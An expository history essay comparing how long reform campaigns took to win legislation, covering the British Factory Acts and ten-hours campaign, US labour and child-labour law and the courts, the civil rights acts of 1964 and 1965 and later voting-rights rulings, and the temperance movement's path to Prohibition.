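Early mills depended heavily on pauper apprentices, many of them orphans whom parish authorities had sent to work far from home. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* puts their number in the cotton mills at about 20,000 in 1800. In 1784 Manchester doctors investigated a fever outbreak at a mill owned by Robert Peel, father of the future prime minister. Peel later became an MP and in 1802 secured an act that limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day, phased out night work for them and required some schooling. According to its text in UK Parliament's *1802 Factory Act*, the act applied to any mill with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers, but it limited hours only for apprentices.

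Enforcement depended on volunteers. Magistrates appointed a clergyman and a justice of the peace as visitors, and these men often knew the mill owners. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that appointments had tailed off, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Peel was one of the few who still did. The act was also becoming outdated, because steam power let owners build in towns and hire local children who were not apprentices.

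In 1815 Peel and Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mill in Scotland, tried to ban the employment of children under ten. The act passed in 1819 banned only those under nine, and only from cotton mills. Magistrates could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that its owner was breaking the law, and by 1825 there had been two prosecutions.

The 1833 act covered wool, flax and other textiles as well as cotton. Children aged 9 to 13 could work up to eight hours a day. Older children, up to age 18, could work up to twelve hours a day and 69 hours a week, according to the clauses printed by The Victorian Web. Younger children also had to attend school for two hours a day, but the act provided no money for this, according to an introduction to UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833*. There were four inspectors for 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. At three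 mills a day, the inspectors would each have needed about a year to visit their share of the mills once. Many owners ignored the law.

| Act | Whose hours it limited | Main weakness | Years since Cromford, 1771 | Years since Oastler's letter, 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices: 12 a day | Unpaid visitors | 31 | – |
| 1819 | Cotton workers under 16: 12 a day | Two sworn witnesses needed for an inspection | 48 | – |
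| 1833 | Textile workers aged 9–13: 8 a day; up to 18: 12 a day | Four inspectors | 62 | 3 |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13–18 in textiles: 10 a day | Staggered shifts | 76 | 17 |
| 1850 | The same workers: 60 a week, within fixed hours | Fixed hours did not apply to children | 79 | 20 |
| 1853 | Children brought within the fixed hours | Textiles only | 82 | 23 |

### The ten-hours campaign

In his 1830 letter, Oastler wrote that child workers in Bradford were worse off than slaves on sugar plantations. Millworkers in Yorkshire and Lancashire organised Short Time Committees, which asked for a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. Many hoped this would shorten the adults' day too, because mills would be unable to run without their younger workers. The letter is a good start date because it opened the campaign for the ten-hour day, which makes the wait for the 1847 act 17 years. Counting from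 the attempt by Owen and Peel in 1815 would make it 32 years.

Michael Sadler introduced a ten-hours bill in 1832, but the Commons sent it to a committee, and he failed to win a seat at the next election. His committee's evidence about beatings and exhaustion shocked the public. MPs objected that he had heard only his own side's witnesses, and a new commission investigated. It recommended eight hours for children under 13 and expected owners to employ them in two shifts, which would let adults work a 15-hour day. The campaigners had tried to obstruct the commission and wanted a different bill, so the 1833 act benefited younger children without meeting the ten-hours demand.

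Progress then stalled for more than a decade. In 1843 a government factory bill proposed new schools under Church of England control. Nonconformists, who objected to the schools on religious grounds rather than to shorter hours, sent in petitions with about two million signatures, and the government dropped the bill that session. In 1844 the Commons rejected a twelve-hour limit by 186 votes to 183 and a ten-hour limit by 188 to 181. Ministers made clear they would resign if the ten-hour side won, and the act that passed kept the twelve-hour day but extended the limit to women.

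In 1846 a ten-hours bill lost by 203 votes to 193. In 1847 much the same bill won its second reading by 195 to 87, almost entirely because 116 fewer members voted against it. Peel's son, the prime minister, had split the Conservatives in 1846 by repealing the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Many Conservatives who had voted with him against the factory bill no longer felt loyal to him and abstained. A slump had also left many mills working fewer than ten hours a day, so the limit would cost their owners little at first.

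The campaigners deserve credit for having a bill and many supporters ready. They held 21 meetings in the textile towns to show that workers wanted a ten-hour day even if their wages fell. But a quarrel over grain probably determined the year the bill passed, much as the Tory split over Catholic rights had affected when emancipation came.

After 1847, owners kept their mills open for long days and staggered their workers' shifts, which made it very hard for inspectors to prove that anyone had worked more than ten hours. The courts were reluctant to stop them, and by 1850 Lord Ashley, the campaign's leader in Parliament, thought the 1847 act had been nullified. The 1850 act required women and young people to work within the same twelve-hour period, with 90 minutes for meals. This allowed ten and a half hours of work on weekdays, so strictly speaking the campaign did not get its ten-hour day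 until January 1875, when an act of 1874 took effect, 44 years after Oastler's letter.

### Whether child labour was already falling

The economist Clark Nardinelli argued that the Factory Acts get too much credit for reducing child labour. He concluded that new technology reduced the demand for child workers while rising incomes reduced the supply, in a passage quoted by the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek (*Quotation of the Day*, 2023). If he is right, the Acts partly formalised a change that was already happening, and the years of campaigning measure how long the law took to catch up with it.

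Galbi (1994) reports in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* that the share of children in English cotton factories fell significantly before the first effective factory law in the early 1830s. The first mills hired children because adults with no factory experience were not very productive. As the industry grew, more adults had that experience, and owners hired them instead of children.

The number of working children can rise even as their share of the workforce falls. If children went from 40% of 100,000 workers to 20% of 250,000, for example, their number would rise from 40,000 to 50,000. The economic historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, quoted in DBx's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), write that the number of working children in Britain peaked in the 1830s. They say this was before effective laws because they treat the 1847 act as the first enforceable one. Anyone who considers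 the 1833 act the first enforceable one can read the same peak as evidence that the law worked.

The owners' reaction is the strongest evidence that the 1833 act had some effect. Its inspectors reported in 1835 that there were too few children to run two shifts, and West Riding owners agitated to relax or repeal the act, which they would have had little reason to do if it had cost them nothing. The ban on children under nine probably had less effect, since few of them still worked in factories by then. Parliament may have found it easy to pass because most owners had already given up the practice.

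Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objects to Nardinelli's argument that child labour was a sensible response by families to the opportunities of industrialisation. Humphries doubts that a model of individual choice describes the decisions that sent young children into dreadful workplaces, and thinks economic theory should be used alongside historical judgement, not in place of it. This is a good objection to calling child labour a free choice, but it does not show that the law caused the decline in child labour.

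*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) combines children's age certificates and school attendance records from cotton factories with the 1851 census. The 1833 act had made such paperwork a condition of employment, so at least some mills were formally complying with it.

### American law and the courts

American factory industry is usually dated from 1790, when Samuel Slater began spinning cotton by water power at Pawtucket, Rhode Island, with children as his first workers. Protective law followed 47 years later, roughly as fast as in Britain. Whaples identifies the earliest restriction as an 1837 Massachusetts law that barred children under 15 from manufacturing work unless they had attended school for three months of the previous year. Most state laws before 1880 were weak and had little provision for enforcement. New Hampshire passed a ten-hour law in 1847, for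 example, but let workers sign contracts for longer days. Massachusetts limited women and children to ten hours in 1874.

Unions also won an early but limited victory in court. In *Commonwealth v. Hunt* (1842), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a union of Boston bootmakers was not a criminal conspiracy merely because its members refused to work alongside non-members. The ruling was binding only in Massachusetts, and conspiracy prosecutions reappeared after the Civil War. From the 1880s employers increasingly asked judges for injunctions, orders that could stop a strike or boycott before any trial. By the early twentieth century judges had effectively outlawed many ordinary union tactics.

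The Knights of Labor, founded in 1869, tried to organise skilled and unskilled workers together and had around 700,000 members at its peak in 1886. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), founded that year, was a more durable alliance of mostly skilled trades. Its leaders generally preferred bargaining to legislation on men's hours, and their main demand of Congress was relief from injunctions. They thought they had won it with the Clayton Act of 1914, but the Supreme Court read that law so narrowly in 1921 that injunctions continued. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 took away most of federal judges' power to issue injunctions in labour disputes.

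Courts also delayed limits on working hours. New York restricted bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week in 1895, but the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), ruling that it interfered with freedom of contract. The delay was shorter for women, and the court accepted a ten-hour law for them in 1908. In 1917 it let Oregon impose a ten-hour day on men in factories too, with overtime allowed at higher pay.

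Child labour shows most clearly how long the courts delayed reform. The campaign's usual start date is 1904, when reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee, the first national body devoted to the issue. The Knights had already demanded a ban on factory work for children under 14 in 1878, but as one item in a long programme. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' account includes Camella Teoli, a young Italian immigrant who worked in a mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, and later spoke before Congress. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14.

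The law was in force for about nine months. A father in North Carolina sued so that his two sons could keep working in a cotton mill, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had exceeded its power over trade. Congress then put a 10% tax on the yearly net profits of businesses that employed under-age children, but the court struck that down in 1922. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restored a federal ban, and the court upheld it in 1941. Starting in 1904, the campaign took 12 years to get a law through Congress and another 22 to get one that lasted.

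The court caused only part of the 22-year delay. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let it regulate child labour despite the court's rulings, but by 1937 only 28 of the necessary 36 states had ratified it. States could also still pass their own laws after the *Hammer* ruling, but those that relied most on child workers were often the least willing to do so, which was why reformers had wanted a federal law.

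| Start date | End date | Years | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790, Slater's mill | 1837, Massachusetts schooling law | 47 | From industrialisation to the first state restriction |
| 1790, Slater's mill | 1935, Wagner Act | 145 | From industrialisation to a broad federal right to organise |
| 1790, Slater's mill | 1938, Fair Labor Standards Act | 148 | From industrialisation to lasting federal rules on pay, hours and child labour |
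| 1886, AFL founded | 1932, Norris–LaGuardia Act | 46 | From a lasting national federation to relief from injunctions |
| 1886, AFL founded | 1935, Wagner Act | 49 | From the same federation to a duty on employers to bargain |
| 1904, National Child Labor Committee | 1916, first federal child labour law | 12 | From national campaign to first passage |
| 1904, National Child Labor Committee | 1938, Fair Labor Standards Act | 34 | From national campaign to a law that survived |

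The Wagner Act, formally the National Labor Relations Act, protected workers who joined unions and required employers to bargain with a union chosen by most of their workers. Many employers ignored it until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937, again by five to four. For workers whose employers were waiting for the ruling, 1937 is the better end date, 51 years after the AFL was founded in 1886.

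The 1938 act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and required extra pay after 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940. Congress left farm and domestic workers out of both acts, and these were among the most common jobs for Black workers in the South. It extended the minimum wage to some farm workers only in 1966 and to most domestic workers only in 1974.

In 1947 unions lost some of what they had gained in 1935. Congress overrode President Truman's veto to pass the Taft–Hartley Act, which banned workplaces that hired only union members, restricted sympathy boycotts and let states forbid contracts that required workers to pay union dues. The right to organise survived, so 1935 can still serve as an end date, but the version of the law most favourable to unions lasted only twelve years.

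### Why the Wagner Act passed in 1935

The AFL had existed for almost half a century by 1935, so its founding does little to explain why the law passed that year. Goldfield (1989), in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, argues that labour unrest and radical organisers pushed politicians to pass it, largely to contain a movement they could no longer ignore. Strikes had spread from 1933, and in 1934 they shut down much of Minneapolis, San Francisco and the textile industry.

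Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield (1990) debated the point the following year in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy*. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold put more weight on the liberal Democrats who gained strength in Congress at the 1934 election, on reformers such as Senator Robert Wagner, and on the failure of the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. That act had promised workers the right to organise but gave officials little power to enforce it. *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* describes an older version of this disagreement, between historians who thought government had made rapid union growth possible and those who saw the law as a reluctant response to militancy.

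The order of events favours Skocpol and Finegold's explanation of why the law passed in 1935. Wagner introduced an earlier bill in March 1934, but Congress shelved it that June, while major strikes were still under way. The Senate passed his new bill by 63 to 12 in May 1935, after the 1934 election. Unrest alone had also failed to produce a comparable law in 1919, when about four million workers went on strike, compared with about one and a half million in 1934.

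Goldfield has a stronger case on why the bill existed at all. A sympathetic Congress would have had less reason to spend time on union recognition if workers had been quiet, and some of the new members may have owed their seats to the same discontent that produced the strikes. The evidence is consistent with unrest putting the law on the agenda and the election letting it pass. On that explanation, the law took about two years from the first strikes of 1933, but this count leaves out the Depression that helped cause them and the decades in which unions had struck without getting such a law.

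### Polanyi's countermovement

In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) offered a more general explanation of protective laws. He argued that people are not goods produced for sale, so a society that leaves their work entirely to the market will do itself terrible damage. As markets expand, a countermovement therefore arises to restrain them. Polanyi applied this "double movement" to labour, land and money, which were protected by factory acts, farm tariffs and central banks respectively.

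Polanyi's dates for Britain fit poorly with his argument that a competitive labour market provoked protective laws. He wrote that England had no such market until 1834, when Parliament reformed the Poor Law and ended a system that topped up low wages from local taxes, and that protection then set in "almost simultaneously". But Parliament had already passed factory acts in 1802, 1819 and 1833. A defender could argue that the 1802 act only extended the old rules on apprentices and that the 1819 act was not enforced in practice. The 1833 act is harder to dismiss, although it came only a year before the Poor Law reform.

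Polanyi also claimed that "laissez-faire was planned; planning was not", meaning that governments created free markets deliberately, while restrictions on them developed piecemeal. He was mainly describing the later nineteenth century, when Parliament regulated matters ranging from mines to food inspection without a common design. The ten-hours campaign, however, was planned. He credited its success to "enlightened reactionaries" among the landowners and thought working people had hardly mattered. Conservative votes were essential in 1847, but millworkers had organised the committees, meetings and petitions that kept the demand before Parliament.

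Polanyi argued that American workers needed little protection while they could move to free land in the West (until the 1890s) and employers could draw on unlimited immigration (until the First World War). Once both had ended, he argued, the United States caught up with Europe. His account fits the federal laws of the 1930s well but fits state laws badly, because Massachusetts was restricting child labour in 1837 and New York was limiting bakers' hours in 1895. Americans wanted protection long before his theory implies they needed it, and judges often delayed it.

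The bigger difficulty is that the theory does not predict how long a countermovement should take. After the first mills opened, Britain took 62 years to pass a law with paid inspectors, and American workers took 145 years to win a broad federal right to organise. Moving the date at which a true market in labour began would make Polanyi's theory fit both delays, and almost any other.

He was more useful on what a movement can achieve before it wins. Writing about the enclosure of common land under the Tudors, he argued that laws which failed to stop a change could still slow it enough for people to adjust. Factory reformers had a success of that kind in 1836. A government bill to let children of 12 work twelve hours a day again passed its second reading by only 178 votes to 176. Ministers then dropped the bill, and the eight-hour limit for those children remained.

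## The US civil rights movement and the acts of 1964 and 1965

The Senate was the biggest obstacle to civil rights legislation. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but Congress took another ten years to pass a strong civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination and segregation in places such as hotels and restaurants. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests that Southern officials used to turn Black voters away, and let the federal government register voters itself.

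President Johnson signed the two acts on 2 July 1964 and 6 August 1965, and the intervals in the table below end on those dates. Intervals that began before 1963 are in calendar years.

| Start date | To the 1964 act | To the 1965 act | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909, National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) founded | 55 years | 56 years | National organising against segregation |
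| About 1930, NAACP plans its lawsuits | 34 years | 35 years | A sustained legal strategy |
| 1941, threatened march on Washington | 23 years | 24 years | The turn to mass action aimed at the president |
| 1954, *Brown v. Board of Education* | 10 years | 11 years | Time since the courts rejected school segregation |
| 1955, Montgomery bus boycott | 9 years | 10 years | Sustained mass protest in the South |
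| 1960, student sit-ins | 4 years | 5 years | Protest across the whole region |
| April 1963, Birmingham campaign | 15 months | 28 months | The final push for the 1964 act |
| March 1965, Selma marches | – | 5 months | The final push for the 1965 act |

Montgomery is the usual starting point. Morris (1999), in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement*, counts roughly from there when he writes that the movement overthrew Jim Crow, the Southern system of segregation, "in a matter of ten years". But he also describes boycotts of segregated streetcars in most major Southern cities between 1900 and 1906, so the count could reasonably start even before the NAACP's founding. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, and Black Southerners waited 95 years for a law that made the ban effective.

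### Bills that died in the Senate

The NAACP's first major bill in Congress was against lynching. Leonidas Dyer, a Missouri Republican, wanted the federal government to prosecute people who took part in lynchings and fine counties that failed to prevent them. The House passed his bill on 26 January 1922, according to the History News Network. Southern Democrats in the Senate then filibustered it, talking for as long as necessary to prevent a vote. The only formal way to stop them was a cloture motion, which needed a two-thirds majority.

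Republicans gave up on the bill on 2 December. The Washington Post's *For 100 years the filibuster has been used to deny Black rights* (2021) shows that some of them had never tried very hard to pass it. Many had backed it to attract Black voters before the midterm elections, and leading Republicans such as William Borah refused to support cloture because they thought the bill was unconstitutional.

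Filibusters also killed anti-lynching bills in the 1930s, as Little describes. In 1938 supporters had expected about 70 senators to back one, but Time reported that cloture failed by 37 votes to 51. Jenkins (2012), in *Initial Policy Breakthroughs*, adds that in the 1940s the Senate also blocked House-passed bills on poll taxes and fair employment.

The filibuster probably doesn't explain the whole delay. The Senate held eleven cloture votes on civil rights bills between 1938 and 1962. All failed, and only four won even a simple majority. Some senators from small states supported civil rights but opposed cloture because they saw the filibuster as their protection against larger states. Others could safely promise to vote for a bill they knew would never reach a vote.

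Fair employment is the best example of Senate rules holding back a majority. Senators voted to end debate on a fair employment bill by 48 to 36 in 1946 and by 55 to 33 in July 1950, but both votes fell short of the number needed for cloture. Congress didn't ban job discrimination until 1964, so the filibuster may have delayed a law by as much as 18 years. However, the House had already stripped the 1950 bill of its enforcement powers, so without a filibuster Congress might have passed a weak law that needed replacing later.

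### Lawsuits and a march that never happened

The NAACP had more success in court. Around 1930 it began planning a series of lawsuits against segregated education, which led to *Brown* 24 years later. The Supreme Court was also becoming more sympathetic. According to the sociologist Doug McAdam, it ruled in favour of Black claimants in 43% of 53 racial cases between 1876 and 1930, and in 91% of 75 cases between 1931 and 1955.

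Southern schools desegregated slowly after *Brown*. The court left desegregation to local authorities, and ten years after the ruling only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Counted from 1930, the lawsuits took 24 years to win the ruling, but after 34 years they had still not desegregated schools for most Black pupils in the South.

The quickest win came from the threat of a march. In January 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph called for a march on Washington against discrimination in the defence industries. Thousands of people prepared to go. On 25 June President Roosevelt banned such discrimination by executive order, and Randolph called off the march. The order also led to a Fair Employment Practices Committee, but Southern Democrats cut off its funding after the war. The campaign took about five months to win a temporary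 measure and 23 years to win a permanent law, in 1964.

### What the long buildup supplied

McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) is the most cited academic book on the movement. Its "political process" model attributes protest to political opportunities, organisation and "cognitive liberation", people's growing belief that they can change their situation. *Understanding the Civil Rights Movement* (2022) stresses that economic forces underlie all three. The most important force was the decline of cotton farming, which had tied most Black Southerners to white landowners through debt.

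*Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes* (Oliver, 2014) collects many of McAdam's figures. The number of Black farm operators fell from 915,000 in 1920 to 267,000 in 1959. Many people moved to Southern cities, and the urban share of the South's Black population rose from 34% in 1930 to 58% in 1960. City churches had larger congregations, more money and better-educated ministers than rural ones, and their members depended less on white employers.

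Other Black Southerners moved north, where they could vote. Of those who left the South between 1910 and 1960, 87% settled in seven industrial states that presidential candidates badly needed to win. The country's Black population grew by 92% over that period, while the number of Black people voting in presidential elections grew by 800%. Even well-organised campaigners in the South could not have produced those votes in a few years.

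Black colleges grew partly because of the lawsuits. They had only 2,641 students in 1915–16 and about 12,900 in 1928. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that Missouri had to admit a Black applicant to its law school or provide a separate one, Southern states put more money into Black colleges to keep their white universities segregated. In 1960 students from those colleges led the sit-ins.

McAdam traced 74% of movement events in the late 1950s to churches, colleges and the NAACP, which either organised them or were the source of earlier events that set them off. He also found that outside money mostly arrived after protest had begun. This suggests that wealthy donors couldn't simply have started the movement earlier, though they might still have helped indirectly by funding colleges or lawyers.

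Aldon Morris put more weight on local organisation. Oliver's *lecture/reading notes for Social Movements classes* (2014) describe Morris's idea of "movement centres", local alliances of churches and groups that had previously competed. Their leader was often a minister new to the city, as Martin Luther King was in Montgomery. Local groups mostly funded themselves, while the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), which King led, relied on national fundraising, much of it in Northern Black churches.

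The two accounts differ mainly over how much credit the protesters deserve. Both are compatible with a long preparation followed by a fast campaign, but they are less useful for judging how much preparation was enough. Churches, colleges and Northern votes grew for decades, so almost any year in the 1940s or 1950s could look like the point when conditions were ready.

### Did the red scare delay mass protest?

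Mass protest may have started in the 1940s. Nichter (2014), in *Rethinking the Origins of the Civil Rights Movement*, a University of Wisconsin dissertation, counted anti-racist protests reported in the New York Times from 1946 to 1956. Earlier studies had found very little protest before the bus boycotts, but several relied on the newspaper's condensed annual index, and one left out protests sponsored by unions and left-wing groups. Nichter searched the full text of every fifth day's newspaper, and he and a team of students read about 1,450 articles.

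Direct action rose from 1946 to 1948, fell sharply in 1949 and 1950, and stayed low until 1956. Nichter links the fall to the red scare, the campaign against Communists and suspected sympathisers. The American Veterans Committee, for example, an interracial group that picketed segregated businesses, set up about 1,000 local chapters in three years but then lost most of its members amid disputes over whether to expel Communists.

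The dates fit this explanation well but don't rule out others. President Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948, which may have satisfied some protesters. The 1948 election could also have inflated that year's protest count, although Nichter still finds a smaller peak after removing protests by the left-wing Progressive Party. The evidence from the South is thin because the Times had one full-time reporter there, who refused to fly. The sample for 1954 contained no protests.

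If the red scare interrupted the movement, it probably delayed mass protest by no more than about eight years, from the peak of 1948 to the boycotts of 1956. It may have delayed legislation by less, because an earlier wave of protest would have had fewer Northern Black voters behind it and hardly any television coverage.

Historians disagree about whether the activism of the 1940s was part of the same movement. Supporters of the "long civil rights movement" thesis, a phrase Jacquelyn Dowd Hall popularised in 2005, start the story in the 1930s, with an alliance of Black organisations, industrial unions and the left. On that view, the acts of 1964 and 1965 took about thirty years, and the Montgomery bus boycott revived an existing movement. Critics, including Steven Lawson, who wrote the essay "Long Origins of the Short Civil Rights Movement", reply that white racism was too entrenched for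 mostly white unions to play more than a small part, and that Communists put loyalty to the Soviet Union first.

Nichter's best evidence for continuity is that people with backgrounds in the old left helped to found, staff and fund the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC). But activists can carry skills from one movement into another, so this doesn't settle when to start counting. Thirty years is a better estimate of how long the cause took, and ten of the time from sustained mass protest to national law.

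### From Montgomery to Birmingham

Even the mass phase has more than one possible beginning. *The origins of the civil rights movement* (Morris, 1984) starts in 1953, the year of a bus boycott in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023) notes that this boycott influenced the leaders in Montgomery.

The Montgomery boycott began on 5 December 1955 and lasted just over a year. It ended after the Supreme Court declared bus segregation in Alabama unconstitutional. The city had not given in after eleven months, and the change came through a lawsuit, although Morris treats the ruling as a response to the protest. The boycott showed that a whole community could keep up a protest, but it is unclear whether it would have won without the lawsuit.

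Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1957, the first civil rights law since 1875, less than two years after the boycott began. Jenkins attributes the act largely to electoral calculation, since President Eisenhower thought his party needed Black votes and Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted to run for president. Southern senators removed the strongest provisions before allowing it to pass, and the act did little to help Black Southerners vote.

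On 1 February 1960, four students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. By 1 April there had been sit-ins in at least 70 cities. *The Young*, an eyewitness report in Dissent, found no central organisation behind them, but quoted a student who said, "we have been planning it all our lives." Morris found at least 16 earlier sit-ins and describes how the SCLC organiser Ella Baker telephoned people she knew at colleges to get more sit-ins started.

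Churches may have played a less direct role than his account suggests. Among 255 Black college students surveyed in the South in 1962, frequent churchgoers were less likely to have joined a sit-in, though activist ministers made protest more likely.

Years of organisation did not guarantee a win. In Albany, Georgia, demonstrators paralysed the city in 1961 and 1962, but the police made mass arrests without public violence and the authorities conceded nothing. SCLC planned its next campaign, in Birmingham, Alabama, much more carefully. It combined a boycott of downtown shops with mass marches, and television showed the police attacking demonstrators. Morris cites a count of 758 demonstrations in 186 Southern cities in the ten weeks that followed, with at least 14,733 arrests. President Kennedy sent Congress a civil rights bill in June 1963.

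### How the filibuster broke

The House passed the bill in February 1964, and its supporters placed it directly on the Senate calendar to avoid a hostile committee. Southern senators filibustered it for 60 working days, according to the U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended*. DocsTeach's *Cloture Motion for the Civil Rights Act of 1964* counts 55, starting a few days later.

Cloture required 67 votes, and Democrats could not supply them because their Southern members were leading the filibuster. So Hubert Humphrey, who managed the bill, worked with the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, on a new version. It gave local agencies a larger role in settling complaints and limited when the attorney general could sue over discrimination by businesses. On 10 June the Senate voted for cloture by 71 to 29, with 44 Democrats and 27 Republicans in favour. It passed the bill on 19 June by 73 to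 27.

In May 1962 a cloture motion on a narrower bill about literacy tests had won only 43 votes. Eleven of the senators who voted for cloture in 1964 had never done so on civil rights before, and the motion would have failed without them. Richard Russell, who led the Southern opposition, blamed pressure from Johnson and the clergy. The Birmingham protests had also made the issue urgent, and Kennedy's assassination had made Johnson, a much more skilful legislator, president. The vote alone doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered, and statistical studies of the period reach different conclusions about how much protest changed opinion.

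The Voting Rights Act then passed quickly. SCLC began its Selma campaign in January 1965, and Johnson had already told the Justice Department to work on a voting bill. On 7 March, state troopers and sheriff's deputies beat marchers in Selma. Johnson asked Congress for a voting law eight days later, the Senate ended another filibuster in May, and the act became law five months after the beatings. The marches probably produced a stronger and earlier law, but those five months cover only the last step of the process, after the Senate had shown that it could defeat a filibuster.

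### Registration, and what the courts did later

The Voting Rights Act worked unusually fast. In Mississippi, about 7% of eligible Black residents were registered before the act and about 60% by 1967. In Alabama, the share rose from about 19% to 52%. This is strong evidence that officials, rather than apathy, had kept most eligible Black residents off the rolls. August 1965 is a good end date for winning access to the ballot, give or take two years.

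Southern states then found other ways to limit Black political power. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026) describes how they used district maps and at-large elections, in which a white majority could choose every member of a council. In 1980 the Supreme Court made such practices hard to challenge without proof of discriminatory intent. Congress reversed that ruling only two years later by amending Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover discriminatory results.

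Another part of the act required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The requirement was temporary, but Congress renewed it four times, most recently in 2006. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), after the requirement had been in force for 48 years, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. In 2021 the court also made it harder to challenge voting rules under Section 2 of the act.

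The latest and probably most damaging decision for minority representation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black congressional district. It held that Section 2 applies to district maps only when there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that still meets the state's political goals. They must also show that party does not explain racial differences in voting.

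NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that the decision "all but guts" the Voting Rights Act, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) wrote that it stopped short of gutting Section 2. Section 2 is still law, but Karlan (2026) argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* that it now bans only purposeful dilution of minority votes, and the text of the opinion largely supports her reading. Race and party overlap heavily in the South, so a state can often defend a map that weakens Black voters by arguing that it meant to weaken Democrats.

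*Callais* ended most of the protection against discriminatory maps 44 years after Congress added it in 1982. It did not bring back literacy tests or take away anyone's registration, so in the narrow sense the victory of 1965 stands. PBS Wisconsin reported that the effect on Congress might be greater in 2028 than in 2026, because most filing deadlines had already passed. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes an immediate consequence in Mississippi, where Black residents had won the prospect of special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. *Callais* undid that victory, and the plaintiffs said they would keep going.

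## National Prohibition and its repeal

The temperance movement tried to protect its main victory from later politicians by writing it into the Constitution. The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in January 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. It is the only amendment ever repealed. Ratification came 93 years after the founding of the American Temperance Society in 1826, and repeal came 15 years after opponents of the ban founded their main organisation in November 1918.

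Those figures make repeal look six times as fast because the two counts start at very different stages. Temperance campaigners spent most of the nineteenth century asking for pledges, local rules and state laws. The organisation that won the Prohibition amendment first appealed publicly for one in November 1913 and got it about five years later, so by that measure repeal was the slower campaign.

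### From pledges to state bans

The American Temperance Society asked people to give up spirits voluntarily. According to Kyvig's *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979), evangelical Protestant churches led the early temperance movement. In the mid-1820s, the minister Lyman Beecher and others came to believe that even moderate drinking led to drunkenness. Temperance campaigners were repeatedly disappointed by the results of their pledge drives, and by the 1840s they were asking for laws instead.

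In 1851 Maine banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks, and a dozen states soon copied it. If the 1851 law counts as a win, the movement took 25 years to succeed in Maine. But Maine and the states that copied it repealed these laws before the end of the decade.

The movement revived after the Civil War. Campaigners founded the Prohibition Party in 1869 and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) in 1874. The WCTU had over 150,000 dues-paying members by 1892, according to Economic Historian's *Prohibition in the United States*. Five states adopted bans in the 1880s, but only Maine, Kansas and North Dakota kept theirs for long.

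The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) and the Prohibition Party both combined prohibition with other causes, and the party won only a small fraction of the vote when it ran against Republicans and Democrats. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry* credits the WCTU with drawing millions of women into politics, but not with much progress toward a national ban.

### How the Anti-Saloon League worked

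The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893 and became a national body in 1895, worked only on alcohol. It endorsed any candidate from either party who would vote against the liquor trade, rather than running its own. It asked its supporters, most of them churchgoers, to vote on that issue alone.

This can give a small group a lot of power in a close race. Suppose one candidate is about to win by 5,100 votes to 4,900. If 101 of the leader's supporters switch sides, the leader loses by 5,001 to 4,999. A bloc of about 1% of the voters is enough, as long as both candidates believe it will switch.

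The League also accepted local bans where it could win them. Under local option, the voters of a town or county decide whether to allow the sale of alcohol. Someone who opposed a statewide ban might still vote to close the saloons nearby. Szymanski, in *Pathways to prohibition*, compares this gradual approach with the campaign of the 1880s, which had limited success, and argues that moderation is sometimes the most effective way to achieve change. A review with the same title, *Pathways to Prohibition* (2004), adds that campaigners needed favourable national conditions to turn local gains into a constitutional amendment.

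The comparison is useful because both campaigns aimed to ban alcohol under the same Constitution, but it is limited because the public had changed too. By the early twentieth century, many Americans believed that better laws could cure social problems. The historian James Timberlake, whom Kyvig quotes, thought the amendment would probably not have passed without the League, and that the League would have failed without that wider enthusiasm for reform.

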